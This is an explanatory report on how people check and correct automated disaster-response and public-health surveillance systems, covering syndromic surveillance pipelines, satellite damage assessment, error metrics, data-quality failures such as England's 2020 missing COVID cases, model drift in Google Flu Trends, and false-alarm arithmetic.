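# Human review and error correction in automated disaster response and public health monitoring

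## What do automated emergency systems do, and where do people check them?

Automated emergency systems help disaster agencies and health departments notice a crisis, measure it and decide where to send aid. They take in more hospital records, satellite and drone images, news reports and sensor readings than staff could review, and turn them into something short enough to act on. *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026) lists river-flood forecasts up to seven days ahead, earthquake detection from the motion sensors in Android phones, and maps of active wildfire boundaries in 34 countries.

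Each of these systems is a pipeline, a chain of automated steps that turns incoming data into a result such as an alert, a map or a count. The usual order is collection, cleaning, data fusion (combining several data sources into one estimate or map), detection, review and a decision. A reviewer is a person who accepts, corrects or rejects what the pipeline produces. Hospital records and satellite images are useful examples because people step in at quite different points in their pipelines.

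### One health record

Suppose someone arrives at a US emergency department with vomiting. The hospital removes identifying details and sends the state or local health department a message with the patient's stated reason for coming (the "chief complaint"), any diagnosis codes and a location. The health department passes the message to the BioSense Platform, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs for its National Syndromic Surveillance Program (NSSP). Syndromic surveillance means monitoring symptoms and use of health services before anyone confirms a diagnosis. CDC's *About NSSP* reports more than 10.2 million messages a day. About 85% of US emergency departments take part, often sending their data within 24 hours of a visit.

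Software then cleans the data. According to CDC's *Keep Records out of the Filtered Zone in BioSense Platform*, it sets aside any message that lacks a date and time, lacks the sending facility's name, or is the wrong message type. A second check moves records with missing core fields into an "exceptions" table. The platform then merges the remaining messages about each visit into a single record. People check this process indirectly. Health department staff read monthly quality reports, see how many records the filter stopped, and contact the hospital or software vendor responsible. Changes to the processing also need checking. When CDC scheduled its move to a new agency-wide platform for May through summer 2026, it promised each health department a detailed comparison of how the old and new platforms process that department's data.

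The record now reaches ESSENCE, the analysis software that epidemiologists use on the platform. Burkom, Loschen and colleagues (2021) describe how it works in *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)*. A keyword program finds "vomiting" in the chief complaint and puts the visit in the gastrointestinal group. ESSENCE counts the visits in each group every day and compares the count with a baseline of recent weeks. This is anomaly detection, which means finding data points that differ from what past or related data would predict. If the measured value crosses a set threshold, the software produces an alert. The tests respond only to unusually high counts, so a collapse in a hospital's reporting during an outbreak triggers no alert. The developers chose this because most low counts have ordinary causes such as closures and system faults.

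Combining data sources can reveal more than a single source does. After a storm caused a long power outage, the Seattle and King County health department combined records of emergency visits and ambulance calls with public utility data to look for carbon monoxide and food poisoning.

An epidemiologist then reviews the alert. Burkom and colleagues stress that the algorithms exist to direct the attention of a small staff, and that successful users do not base a public health response on an alert alone. In Maricopa County, Arizona, the health department had added a search for signs of Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection not endemic there. In June 2018 the search flagged one child's record. Staff contacted the hospital, which reversed a medication decision that might have killed the child. This is a single success that the system's developers chose to report, so it does not show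 how often such calls turn out to be unnecessary, but it illustrates the whole process, from a line of text to a changed treatment.

### One satellite image

The second example is a building damage assessment, which assigns each building a damage level. Bromley, Jauer and Matias describe the first version of a tool that the UN Satellite Centre (UNOSAT) developed with Google and other partners. Analysts first need images of the area from before and after the disaster. Getting them takes from less than a day to several days, and thick cloud can make an image useless. Images from different satellites come in different file formats, so someone has to convert them to a common one. The fusion step lays building outlines over the image, either from a Google model that detects buildings or from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map.

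Damage detection takes two passes. A general-purpose model, given no examples from this disaster, produces a rough heat map that shows analysts where to look. The analysts then compare before and after images for a stratified sample of buildings (drawn separately from different groups, so that uncommon groups are included) and label the damage. A second model is trained further on those labels and classifies the remaining buildings, possibly thousands. An analyst reviews the results, corrects them where necessary and releases the assessment to humanitarian agencies.

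Labelling, the middle step, is the demanding one. The best models needed at least 500 examples of each class, and some disaster areas do not contain 500 damaged buildings. UN Global Pulse, the UN Secretary-General's innovation lab, describes a newer version in which labelling is optional because the tool can produce initial damage scores, along with samples for validation, without extra training. UNOSAT began using the tool operationally in late 2025. After Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica that October, the tool gave preliminary scores to more than 385,000 buildings. The UN Development Programme used the resulting maps to estimate how much debris was in each area and identify which areas to clear first.

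### How to count the mistakes

A false positive is an event or damage that the machine flags but that isn't real, and a false negative is a real event or real damage that it misses. Here are invented counts for a town of 1,000 buildings.

| | Damaged | Not damaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine flags it | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Machine does not flag it | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

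The 40 wrongly flagged buildings are false positives, and the 20 missed ones are false negatives. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real cases that the machine flags: 80 of 100, or 0.80. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged items that are real: 80 of 120, or about 0.67. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × (0.80 × 0.67) / (0.80 + 0.67), or about 0.73, and is high only when both are high. Accuracy, the share of all buildings classified correctly, is 94% here, but this means little because a machine that flagged nothing would score 90%.

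If a perfect reviewer checks the 120 flagged buildings, the reviewer removes all 40 false positives and positive predictive value rises to 1. Sensitivity stays at 0.80 because the 20 missed buildings are among the 880 that nobody reviewed. Reviewing only flagged items cannot raise sensitivity.

All of these scores depend on the reference label, the judgement that testers treat as correct. "Damaged" in the table's top row is such a judgement, usually made by a person looking at an image. When there are several damage levels, researchers often report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each level, which counts a rare level as much as a common one. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) reports a macro F1 of 0.511 across five levels for the best of eight models that grade damage in drone images, tested on disasters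 absent from its training data. The model beat random guessing, which scored 0.175, but still leaves a great deal for a reviewer to correct.

### Why nobody checks everything

There is too much data for people to check all of it. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University, which curates public health data for the whole United States, runs a monitoring system that handles up to 5 million data points a day, according to *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking*, by Joshi, Gormley and colleagues. The team had three data reviewers. At one second per point, checking 5 million points would take all three of them about 58 eight-hour days.

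Images pose an added problem because they are hard to move. Manzini and colleagues write that drone teams at recent disasters delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of imagery a day, and often had to carry it to decision-makers physically because wireless links were too slow. So agencies have to choose where in the pipeline to use their limited human attention.

### Six places to put a person

The earliest point at which people check these systems is the labelling of training data. For the drone model, 130 annotators graded 21,716 buildings, and a two-stage review checked their work. Labelling can also continue during an emergency. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), a review of 51 studies, cites AIDR, a platform on which people label a small set of Twitter messages as a crisis unfolds and the model trains on those labels repeatedly.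 Good labels help a model handle a new kind of disaster, but they cannot catch individual mistakes in its later output. If labels are consistently wrong, the model learns the error, and testers who score it against the same labels will count that error as correct. If the same analysts label the sample and review the results, as can happen in a workflow like UNOSAT's, a misreading they share could pass both checks.

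Checking inputs catches data that are missing, duplicated or in the wrong place. Health analysts often do this on a separate server. CDC's *Replication and the DataMart* explains that this keeps their checks from slowing the main flow. In the drone deployments, misalignment between building outlines and images cut the model's performance by at least 39.1%, so people had to shift the outlines by hand. But a model can still misread good input, and a source that looks sound can carry false content. Mahanta and Johnson's *Beyond the algorithm* gives an example from GANNET SituationHub, a tool that summarises crisis reports from sources that people have selected. After the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the tool automatically took in government propaganda formatted like ordinary crisis news. A local information unit spotted it during manual review, and staff then excluded it.

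Most people picture human oversight as someone reviewing each output. This is feasible when there are few outputs. For Hurricanes Debby and Helene, the drone model assessed 415 buildings in total, and the research team inspected every result before emergency managers received it. A careful reviewer may find a building the model missed on a damage map, because the map shows every building, but a list of alerts shows only what the system has flagged. Joshi and colleagues report that events their reviewers never saw were far more common than events they misjudged. Reviewers can also be subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output even when other available evidence contradicts it.

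A reviewer who checks a sample can cover a much larger output and estimate how often the machine is wrong, and in which direction, but errors outside the sample remain uncorrected. The sample may also miss rare errors entirely. If 1% of a large set of buildings has the wrong grade, a random sample of 100 has a better than one-in-three chance of containing none of the misgraded buildings.

A person who approves a finished product before release can see problems with its framing. GANNET at first merged Gaza and the West Bank into one picture, which hid how much worse conditions in Gaza were. Someone checking facts one at a time might never notice that. The person approving release can also decide who sees the result, as UNOSAT does when it shares assessments of sensitive areas only with selected humanitarian staff. However, a person approving a map of 385,000 buildings does not check the individual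 buildings.

The last check comes after release, when better evidence arrives. UNOSAT, for instance, later compared the Melissa results with assessments that analysts had made by hand. Correction at this stage cannot undo the dispatch of a truck to the wrong town, but it can repair the record and, if someone reports the pattern of errors, the system as well. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who overrides a wrong output and also reports the recurring fault to a separate layer of oversight, where people such as the developers can act on it.

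### Must approve, may intervene, or audits later

Two reviewers looking at the same screen can have very different powers, which Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish by what happens if the reviewer does nothing. If nothing goes out, the reviewer is a gate, or "in the loop", even when a compulsory sign-off has become routine. If the output goes out unless the reviewer steps in, the reviewer is a switch, or "on the loop". Someone who reads the logs a week later can change only how the system behaves in future. Baum and Laux class this auditor as a delayed form of "on the loop", while *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance.

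By this test, the UNOSAT analyst is a gate. The epidemiologist reading ESSENCE is also a gate, at least for the response. Alerts appear without anyone's permission, but a person has to start any investigation. The distinction matters most when there are too few reviewers, because a gate then causes delay, while a switch lets outputs go out on schedule with more errors unchecked.

The European Data Protection Supervisor considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind, because the reviewer can still act before the output takes effect. But it also warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that adding a person does not by itself ensure better outcomes. A reviewer may lack the time, knowledge or authority to disagree, and if reviewers approve every output, the process is close to fully automated. Mahanta and Johnson propose matching the amount of review to the consequences of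 the output. People check background information lightly for obvious errors and closely examine anything that feeds directly into policy or the allocation of aid.

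## What kinds of mistakes do these pipelines make?

Who can catch an error depends largely on where it enters the pipeline. An analyst comparing two satellite images can see that a roof has the wrong damage grade. If cases are missing from a chart of daily cases, a data engineer counting records is more likely to notice than an epidemiologist looking at the chart. Errors enter when data arrive late or not at all, when an agency changes what it counts, when software joins two data sources incorrectly, and when a model is used in conditions unlike those in its training data. Other systems may then use the faulty result as input.

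### Missing and late records

In autumn 2020, England's contact tracers learned days late about 15,841 people who had tested positive for COVID-19. Laboratories sent positive tests daily to Public Health England (PHE), then the national public health agency. An automated process combined the results and passed each case to NHS Test and Trace, whose staff asked infected people whom they had met and told those contacts to isolate. *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2020) attributes the delay to the use of XLS, an old Excel format that holds at most 65,536 rows. Cases beyond that limit did not transfer. PHE should have reported the missing cases between 25 September and 2 October, and they made up 15 to 20% of all new cases in that period. The patients still received their test results, so they had no reason to complain, but tracers failed to reach an estimated 48,000 of their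 close contacts in time.

PHE found the fault overnight on 2 October and had sent all the outstanding cases to tracers by 1am on 3 October, according to Digital Health's *Investigation launched after IT error misses thousands of Covid-19 cases* (2020). When the health secretary, Matt Hancock, later spoke to MPs, tracers had contacted only 51% of those cases. Adding the late cases also distorted the published daily figures, which had averaged 4,853 in the week before the discovery, then jumped to 10,436 on 3 October and 21,140 on 4 October. The Strathspey Herald reported that PHE split the files into smaller ones. This avoids the row limit but would not reveal records lost in some other way.

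Researchers disagree about how much harm the delay did. Fetzer and Graeber worked out how many late referrals each of 315 local areas had, which was largely a matter of chance, and compared how infections then changed in areas with many and few. They estimated that the delay caused 126,836 to 185,188 additional cases and 1,521 to 2,049 additional deaths, but warned against taking these figures at face value. Reviewers at the Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium (2021), a Johns Hopkins project, praised the design but doubted the size of the effect. They cited an estimate of 25 extra infections per late referral, which would require both contacts to be implausibly infectious and tracing to be implausibly successful. The national totals work out to 8 to 12 per late referral, which is lower but still high.

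Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes*, followed individuals instead of areas. They compared 15,285 affected cases with 43,742 unaffected ones from about the same days. For affected cases, tracing took six days from the test instead of three, and tracers completed it for 51% of contacts, compared with 58% in the unaffected group. The people most likely to be harmed were the contacts of those contacts. Among those outside the household, 7.9% caught the virus in the affected group and 5.9% in the unaffected group. Hospital admissions and deaths did not differ significantly.

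This second study could follow only the contacts people named, and deaths were too rare for it to detect a small difference. But it uses records of the people involved, and its results make a toll of 1,500 deaths hard to believe, though the three-day delay is well established.

Late data cause trouble more often than lost data, first creating a false dip and then a false rise. On Thanksgiving Day 2020, The COVID Tracking Project (2020), a volunteer effort to compile US figures, listed 20 states and territories that had not reported and 10 more that had reported only in part. It warned that some would report two days' data the next day. Weekends had a similar effect. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Johns Hopkins Coronavirus Team details lack of daily data on COVID-19*, no more than 17 states reported over any weekend. In one weekly update from the Arizona Department of Health Services,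 about 3,500 of more than 20,000 "new" cases were old ones from a provider that had just begun reporting electronically.

Officials sometimes choose to stop publishing data. Nebraska published nothing for two weeks in summer 2021 after its governor declared the emergency over, as Medical Xpress (2021) reported. Software that stores missing reports as zeros will show such a gap as an improvement.

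### Changed reporting rules

The Johns Hopkins University COVID-19 dashboard faced all of these problems worldwide. It began in January 2020 with data from a single Chinese website. By July it covered more than 3,500 locations and updated every hour, according to *Recognizing the importance of COVID-19 data wrangling*. Code collected the figures it could read from official websites, but people still had to check where each number came from and how the source had collected it. Some of the data were still not machine-readable in March 2022.

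Ensheng Dong and colleagues described the dashboard's methods in 2022. Joshi and colleagues cite that account as an example of monitoring by predefined thresholds. They object that this approach catches the kinds of fault its designers already know about but misses new ones.

Many of the odd numbers in the dashboard's data came from differences in what was being counted, not from errors by the reporting agency. From 14 April 2020, CDC counted probable cases and deaths as well as confirmed ones. Slides by Gardner (2020), whose team ran the dashboard, list three bases for South Dakota's test figures: a seven-day rolling figure from PCR tests, a weekly figure that added antigen tests, and a daily figure that also included both. In September 2020, The COVID Tracking Project changed how it filled in the total test results field for 14 states and territories. This change, rather than any new testing,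 added about 600,000 tests to the national total since March. Gardner's team tried to apply one definition everywhere and follow the latest CDC guidance, but this helps only if the source publishes enough detail to separate the categories.

Such changes were conspicuous because the dashboard recorded cumulative totals, so anyone who wanted daily cases had to subtract the previous day's total from each day's. Suppose a state has 10,000 cases on Monday. On Tuesday it adds 100 new ones and deletes 300 duplicates from last month. The total falls to 9,800, and Tuesday's "new cases" come out at −200. Delphi Group's *JHU Cases and Deaths* warns users about negative counts like this and about false spikes when an authority broadens its definition.

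A negative count is obviously an error, but a positive count that is too low is harder to notice. If the state in the example had deleted 60 duplicates, Tuesday would have shown 40 new cases instead of 100, which would look like good news. Something similar happened in Wisconsin. PBS Wisconsin found that the state had removed at least 331 old cases over two days in March while reporting 556 new ones, so the true number of new cases was at least 887.

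People could correct only some of these faults. When a state released a backlog of deaths, the Johns Hopkins team moved the deaths to the right dates if it knew them. In other cases, according to *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, the anomaly stayed in the final dataset. A reviewer can be sure that a spike is false but unable to correct it, because only the state has the dates of death.

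By September 2022, the Johns Hopkins dashboard was receiving so much less data that it switched from hourly to daily updates. Axios' *Johns Hopkins is reducing its COVID data tracking* (2022) reported that it also dropped testing figures, because so many people were testing at home, where no health authority counted the results.

### Wrong joins between sources

Software combines two tables by matching a value they share, such as an area code or a patient number. The Delphi Group lists mismatched FIPS codes, the numeric codes for US counties, among the geographical exceptions in the Johns Hopkins data. Another exception is Kansas City, Missouri, which lies in four counties, so a case filed under "Kansas City" can't be matched to a single county.

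If the software drops rows it can't match to a county, the national total comes out low, and a simple sum will show the loss. If it assigns those rows to the wrong county, the national total is right but two county figures are wrong, so someone who checks only totals will miss the error.

Joining records of individual people is harder still. To find the affected English cases in the contact-tracing database, Findlater and colleagues matched them in repeated rounds on combinations of NHS number, name, date of birth and postcode. They linked 15,467 of 15,861 records (98%), which left out 394 people. Their starting total also differs by 20 from the number PHE announced. The equivalent error in damage mapping is a building outline that sits a few metres from the building in the image.

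### Models used in unfamiliar conditions

A model can make mistakes even when its inputs arrive complete and on time, because the relationship it learned no longer holds. Researchers call this drift. The best-known example in public health is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 on the idea that people search for flu before they see a doctor. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues explained the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). They tested 50 million common searches against CDC's past figures for flu-like illness and kept the 45 that fitted best. A linear model then used the share of all searches that matched these 45 to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness (both expressed as log-odds). On data held back from the fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with CDC's figures and were available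 one to two weeks earlier.

Google's flu model underestimated the first wave of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which came in spring, outside the usual flu season. After Google revised the model, it began to overestimate flu. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues found that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At times in the 2012–13 season, it predicted more than double the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that CDC measured. They suspected two causes. Google had chosen from millions of searches with only a few flu seasons to fit, so some searches matched because they also peak in winter. Google had also kept changing its search engine, for instance by suggesting searches, which altered what people typed. The second explanation is plausible but hard for outsiders to test. CDC's figures from a few weeks earlier gave a better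 estimate of current flu than Google's model did.

Google stopped publishing its flu estimates in 2015 and passed its search data to researchers. Later models combined searches with measurements of illness. ARGO, which Yang, Santillana and Kou published in 2015, uses searches and past CDC figures, and is refitted every week on the latest two years of data. CDC also began collecting flu forecasts from many outside teams. Emergency-department records, like those analysed by ESSENCE, now provide counts of actual visits within a day or so.

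Comparing the estimates with CDC's later figures showed a hundred misses in the same direction, an error no one could have detected from a single week's estimate. Software can run a similar check continuously. *Computationally Assisted Quality Control for Public Health Data Streams* (Joshi, Mazaitis and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that predicts each day's count and scores how surprising the real count is. While the model fits, the scores (p-values) should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A statistical test triggers retraining when their distribution shifts, and the detector also retrains every three months.

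Damage models rarely get this kind of feedback. After a hurricane, there is no reliable weekly count to compare their estimates with, and responders have made most of their decisions by the time ground surveys arrive.

### Errors passed to later systems

In March 2022, Nevada's reported COVID-19 cases jumped while the real trend was down. Nobody corrected the figures before forecasters used them. Joshi, Mazaitis and colleagues plotted predictions from 30 forecasters who reported to the CDC and found a matching spike. The same thing happened again in July.

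A backlog of old cases reported on one day can make a model predict a surge that isn't happening. For example, a hypothetical state with 100 cases a day adds a backlog of 900 one day and reports 1,000. A model that averages the latest day's count with the daily average for the week before will predict (1,000 + 100) / 2, or 550 cases, for the next day. Several forecasting teams could make this error even if each had a sensible model. It is unclear how much harm the Nevada forecasts did, but a hospital manager who saw several institutions predicting a surge would have had good reason to take it seriously.

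A reviewer could have checked the original figure against neighbouring areas or the state's own counties, as Joshi and colleagues suggest. A surge that stops at the state border, or comes entirely from one county on one day, is probably a reporting problem. This check is best done as early as possible, because correcting the fault at the source means thirty teams don't each have to find it.

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected these teams' forecasts, did have such a process. According to the Hub's notes, its researchers spent many hours on automated anomaly detection but never consistently improved on human judgement. So two people independently reviewed each state's data every week, and the Hub merged their lists of outliers. But the Hub also encouraged teams to train on the Johns Hopkins death counts and then scored their forecasts against those same counts, so any anomaly left in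 the data was part of the reference label.

### Why agreement between sources can mislead

Checking one source against another is sound practice only if the two can be wrong separately. Suppose two detectors look for damaged buildings, and each has a false positive rate of 10%, meaning that it flags 10% of the undamaged ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly flag the same building 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, both will be wrong 10% of the time. For cases in between, with *p* as the false positive rate and *ρ* as the correlation between the two detectors' mistakes, the rate of false agreement is

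*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

which here is 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*. A correlation of one half gives 5.5%.

The effect on a map is large. Suppose a town has 100 damaged and 900 undamaged buildings, each detector finds 80% of the damaged ones, and the same correlation applies to them.

| Correlation between detectors | Damaged buildings both flag | Undamaged buildings both flag | Share of agreed flags that are real |
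|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 72 | about 50 | 59% |
| 1 | 80 | 90 | 47% |

One detector alone would also be right about 47% of its flags. With fully shared mistakes, then, the second detector adds nothing except confidence.

Detectors can make the same mistakes when they rely on the same images, training labels or assumptions. A shadow in a satellite image may mislead every model that uses the image. Two models trained on the same labels may both have learned to treat a blue tarpaulin as a sign of a destroyed roof. Two teams may both assume that a building with an intact roof is safe, and so miss damage to its walls. These shared mistakes can affect any fused damage map, including the one that combined three maps after the 2026 Venezuela earthquakes.

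Case counts have the same weakness, which can be harder to see because the sources have different names. *Web-Based COVID-19 Dashboards and Trackers in the United States* calls the Johns Hopkins operation an "aggregator of aggregators", since it drew on The COVID Tracking Project and another compiler, 1Point3Acres, for its US figures. The same survey found a national dashboard that credited CDC, the World Health Organization (WHO), *The New York Times*, Johns Hopkins and others together, without identifying the source of each number. When two such sites agree, both figures may come from the same state press release.

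### Finding the errors that leave no trace

Some errors produce impossible values, which a few lines of code can find. *A cross-country database of COVID-19 testing* describes checks for negative daily tests, dates out of order and positivity rates above 100%. WHO epidemiologists looked for countries with more intensive-care admissions than hospital admissions, according to *Informing the pandemic response*. Joshi, Mazaitis and colleagues consider negative counts and giant spikes so easy to spot that they very rarely need human review. A Sunday count that would be normal for a Tuesday is harder to notice, and people have the most difficulty with a count that breaks the recent trend but stays within the usual range.

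The faults in this table can look entirely normal to a reviewer who sees only the finished output.

| Fault | What the reviewer sees | Check that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Records lost in transfer | A plausible, slightly low count | Compare the number of records sent with the number received |
| One source stops reporting | A quiet day | Compare each source's volume with what it usually sends on that weekday |
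| Deletions offset new cases | A low but positive count | Compare today's version of past data with yesterday's |
| Cases joined to the wrong area | A correct overall total | Compare each area with its own published figures |
| A model drifts | A smooth, believable curve | Compare estimates with later measurements |
| Sources share a fault | Agreement | Trace each source to its origin and find one with a different origin |

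The easiest way to catch the error in England would have been to compare the number of records sent with the number received. Comparing daily cases with expected volumes would have been less reliable, because reported cases ranged from 3,277 to 5,599 a day in the week before the discovery. A missing fifth would have looked like ordinary variation, and a fall in cases could have been real. This second check works better on each laboratory or hospital separately, because a site that normally sends 200 records and today sends none is noticeable in its own figures but not in a national total.

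*A sub-national real-time epidemiological and vaccination database for the COVID-19 pandemic* describes how a team compiling Canada's COVID-19 figures combined several of these checks. Members who had not entered the day's data reviewed it and compared provincial totals with outside sources. A script then compared the whole dataset with the previous day's version and flagged every change to past figures, which would reveal a hidden deletion like Wisconsin's. These checks take staff time every day, and they cannot find a case that no laboratory recorded or an invented sentence in a language model's summary, since the number of records is correct in both.

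Even a well-checked database may repeat a misleading number. On 3 May 2020, Ecuador corrected its testing figures by adding 4,803 people. The cross-country testing database kept the jump because it was meant to record what governments published. Anyone drawing a trend line from those data needs to know about the correction.

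## Why do outbreak alarms far outnumber outbreaks, and how are they sorted?

Public Health England's records list 67,505 alarms about unusual levels of illness between August 2013 and October 2015. Epidemiologists judged 62 of them, or about one in 1,100, important enough to raise with public health colleagues (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019, *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service*). Outbreaks are rare, and the software was checking more than 12,000 series of daily counts for them, so a ratio like this doesn't mean that it was badly made.

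### How a threshold alarm works

In *Alerting Systems are Incompatible with Modern Public Health Data Monitoring*, Joshi sets out four steps that most alarm systems follow. The software predicts a count, subtracts the prediction from the actual count, adjusts the difference for how much the data normally vary, and sends an alert if the result passes a threshold.

Suppose a hospital recorded 18, 22, 19, 25, 21, 17 and 18 visits for vomiting over the past seven days. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread, is about 2.83. Today there are 30 visits. The standardised difference, or z-score, is

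*z* = (observed − expected) / standard deviation = (30 − 20) / 2.83 ≈ 3.5

The simplest version of CDC's Early Aberration Reporting System produces an alarm at a threshold of 3, according to *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019). Another version leaves the two most recent days out of the baseline so that the start of an outbreak doesn't raise the expected count.

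A seven-day average works badly when patient numbers vary by day of the week. Out-of-hours doctors' services in England see about twice as many patients on a weekend day as on a weekday, so the average is too low for weekends and too high for weekdays.

Public Health England introduced a more careful method, RAMMIE ("rising activity, multi-level mixed effects, indicator emphasis"), in 2013. It fits past daily counts with a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that vary more than pure chance would produce. The model includes terms for the day of the week, the month and public holidays, and it estimates local, regional and national counts together (the "multi-level" part of the name). *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems* explains that RAMMIE also adjusts for changes in the volume of data, using the number of registered patients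 or the day's total activity. Without that adjustment, the extra records from a group of surgeries joining the system could look like an epidemic.

*Retrospective observational study of emergency department syndromic surveillance data during air pollution* describes two thresholds that RAMMIE compares each count with. One is based on the previous two years and shows whether activity is unusual compared with them. The other is based on the previous two weeks and shows a recent rise. The simplified version that Noufaily and colleagues tested raises an alarm only when a count is above three and more than three standard deviations higher than expected. (The paper's sentence swaps "observed" and "expected", apparently by mistake.) In routine use, RAMMIE then prioritises the alarms, and staff received around 100 a day.

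### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a health department tests 10,000 data streams every day and two of them contain a real event. The test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%.

- False alarms: 9,998 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- True alarms: 2 × 0.80 = 1.6 on average
- Positive predictive value: 1.6 / (1.6 + 100) ≈ 1.6%

An alarm has about a 1 in 63 chance of being real. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because streams without an event outnumber those with one by almost 5,000 to one. Even a test that never missed an event would produce 100 false alarms for every 2 true ones, a positive predictive value of about 2%.

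A stricter threshold helps much more, but it misses more events. If the counts follow a bell curve, these error rates imply events that raise a count about 3.2 standard deviations above normal. In the table, the events stay that size while the threshold rises.

| Threshold, in standard deviations | False alarms a day | Sensitivity | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 100 | 80% | 1.6% |
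| 3.1 | 10 | 53% | 10% |
| 3.7 | 1 | 29% | 37% |

With the strictest threshold, staff avoid 99 false alarms a day but miss seven in ten events. Some of those events would grow and cross the threshold later, so staff would detect them late rather than miss them entirely.

Real data are messier than a bell curve, so very strict thresholds are hard to set. Joshi reports that when the Delphi group used outlier alerts, flagging 1% of its data produced more than 10,000 alerts. The team tried flagging 0.01% instead, but many streams had only a few hundred past values, too few to show what a one-in-10,000 day looks like. One standard rule for every stream missed important events in the streams it fitted badly. Adjusting hundreds of streams by hand was tedious, and Delphi switched the alerts off.

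Published test scores can understate the problem of false alarms. Noufaily and colleagues added artificial outbreaks to simulated English data and found that RAMMIE had a positive predictive value of 99%. They warn that this figure isn't very informative, because they had put exactly one outbreak of the kind they were scoring into every simulated series. Positive predictive value depends on how common outbreaks are as well as on how good the detector is, so a score from a test with so many outbreaks is a poor guide to routine surveillance, where outbreaks are rarer.

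In that study, RAMMIE flagged 4.7% of days without a simulated outbreak. At that rate, 12,000 series would produce more than 560 alarms a day. Staff saw far fewer, presumably in part because the live system prioritises its alarms. Farrington Flexible, a method that Public Health England used for weekly reports of infections, flagged only 1.9% of the days without an outbreak. But RAMMIE typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier and was less likely to miss small ones.

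### Alarms with an ordinary cause

Many false alarms have an identifiable cause, although the calculation above treats them as chance. Burkom, Elbert and colleagues (2008), in *Developments in the Roles, Features, and Evaluation of Alerting Algorithms*, list changes in diagnosis coding, in the clinics taking part and in patients' insurance eligibility. Any of these can move a count away from its baseline without any increase in illness. They suggest dividing the count by a related figure, such as total visits, so that a general rise in visits cancels out. In their simulations, this improved detection when the two series were closely related, but dividing by an unrelated series gave worse detection than the count alone.

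These faults still occur. In late 2025 the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which now runs England's syndromic surveillance, was investigating a possible coding problem in online health assessments from the South East. UKHSA's *Remote health advice weekly bulletin 2025 week 48* (2025) advised caution about the recent figures for vomiting, acute respiratory infections and eye problems, and noted that the problem had also affected the national trend. No threshold can separate a coding fault like this from an illness, because both raise the count, so someone has to know about the fault or look into it.

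### 35,000 alerts a week

CDC's copy of ESSENCE, the software that searches US emergency-department data for unusual counts, generated about 35,000 statistical alerts a week by 2019. *What Can You Really Do with 35,000 Statistical Alerts a Week Anyways* (Coletta and Zhou, 2019) reported that some local copies produced up to 5,000 a week. Some states had a good system for dividing the alerts among local health departments, but many lacked the staff, and epidemiologists frequently ignored the alerts altogether.

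Coletta and Zhou at CDC ranked alerts to find the ones worth reading. They ranked an alert higher when its count was larger, when the same county had more alerts for the same syndrome, and when the activity was more recent. They also used a partial chi-square, (observed − expected)² / expected, which measures how large an excess is relative to the expected count. They then reviewed the top 20 and contacted the relevant health department if anything looked unusual.

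Some of the alerts were real clusters. One involved healthcare workers exposed to the bacterium that causes meningococcal disease, and another involved children who needed preventive treatment after contact with a bat at summer camp. Local staff already knew about some of the clusters but not others. The report doesn't give the number of real clusters among the top 20 or check how many ranked lower, so readers can't judge from it how well the ranking worked.

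The averages explain why people stopped reading the alerts. In the lower 95% of the list, the typical alert was for five visits when the software had predicted three, and epidemiologists don't have time to investigate every excess of two patients. The top 5% averaged 27 visits against a predicted 17, but even that shorter list had 1,684 alerts.

### Eighty-five false alarms in Cincinnati

A much smaller system had the same problem. The US Environmental Protection Agency chose Cincinnati to test ways of detecting contaminated drinking water, one of which was to monitor emergency calls for clusters. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data for detection of possible water contamination* (Haas, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) evaluated this monitoring from January 2008 to June 2010.

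Every hour, the software searched the last three weeks of 911 calls about symptoms such as seizures, fainting and trouble breathing. It moved a circle of varying size across the map to find places and periods with more calls than the overall pattern would predict. It then compared the most unusual cluster with results from 999 simulations. If a cluster that unusual would arise by chance less than 2.5% of the time, local epidemiologists received an email. They checked the coding of the calls and looked for a matching trend in other health data before involving the water utility.

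The system sent 85 of these emails before its redesign in May 2009, about five a month, and none was a sign of contaminated water. The average alarm contained only nine calls. One test a day at the 2.5% level should give a false alarm roughly every 40 days. Repeating the test every hour creates many more chances for a false alarm, which is probably one reason the actual rate was higher.

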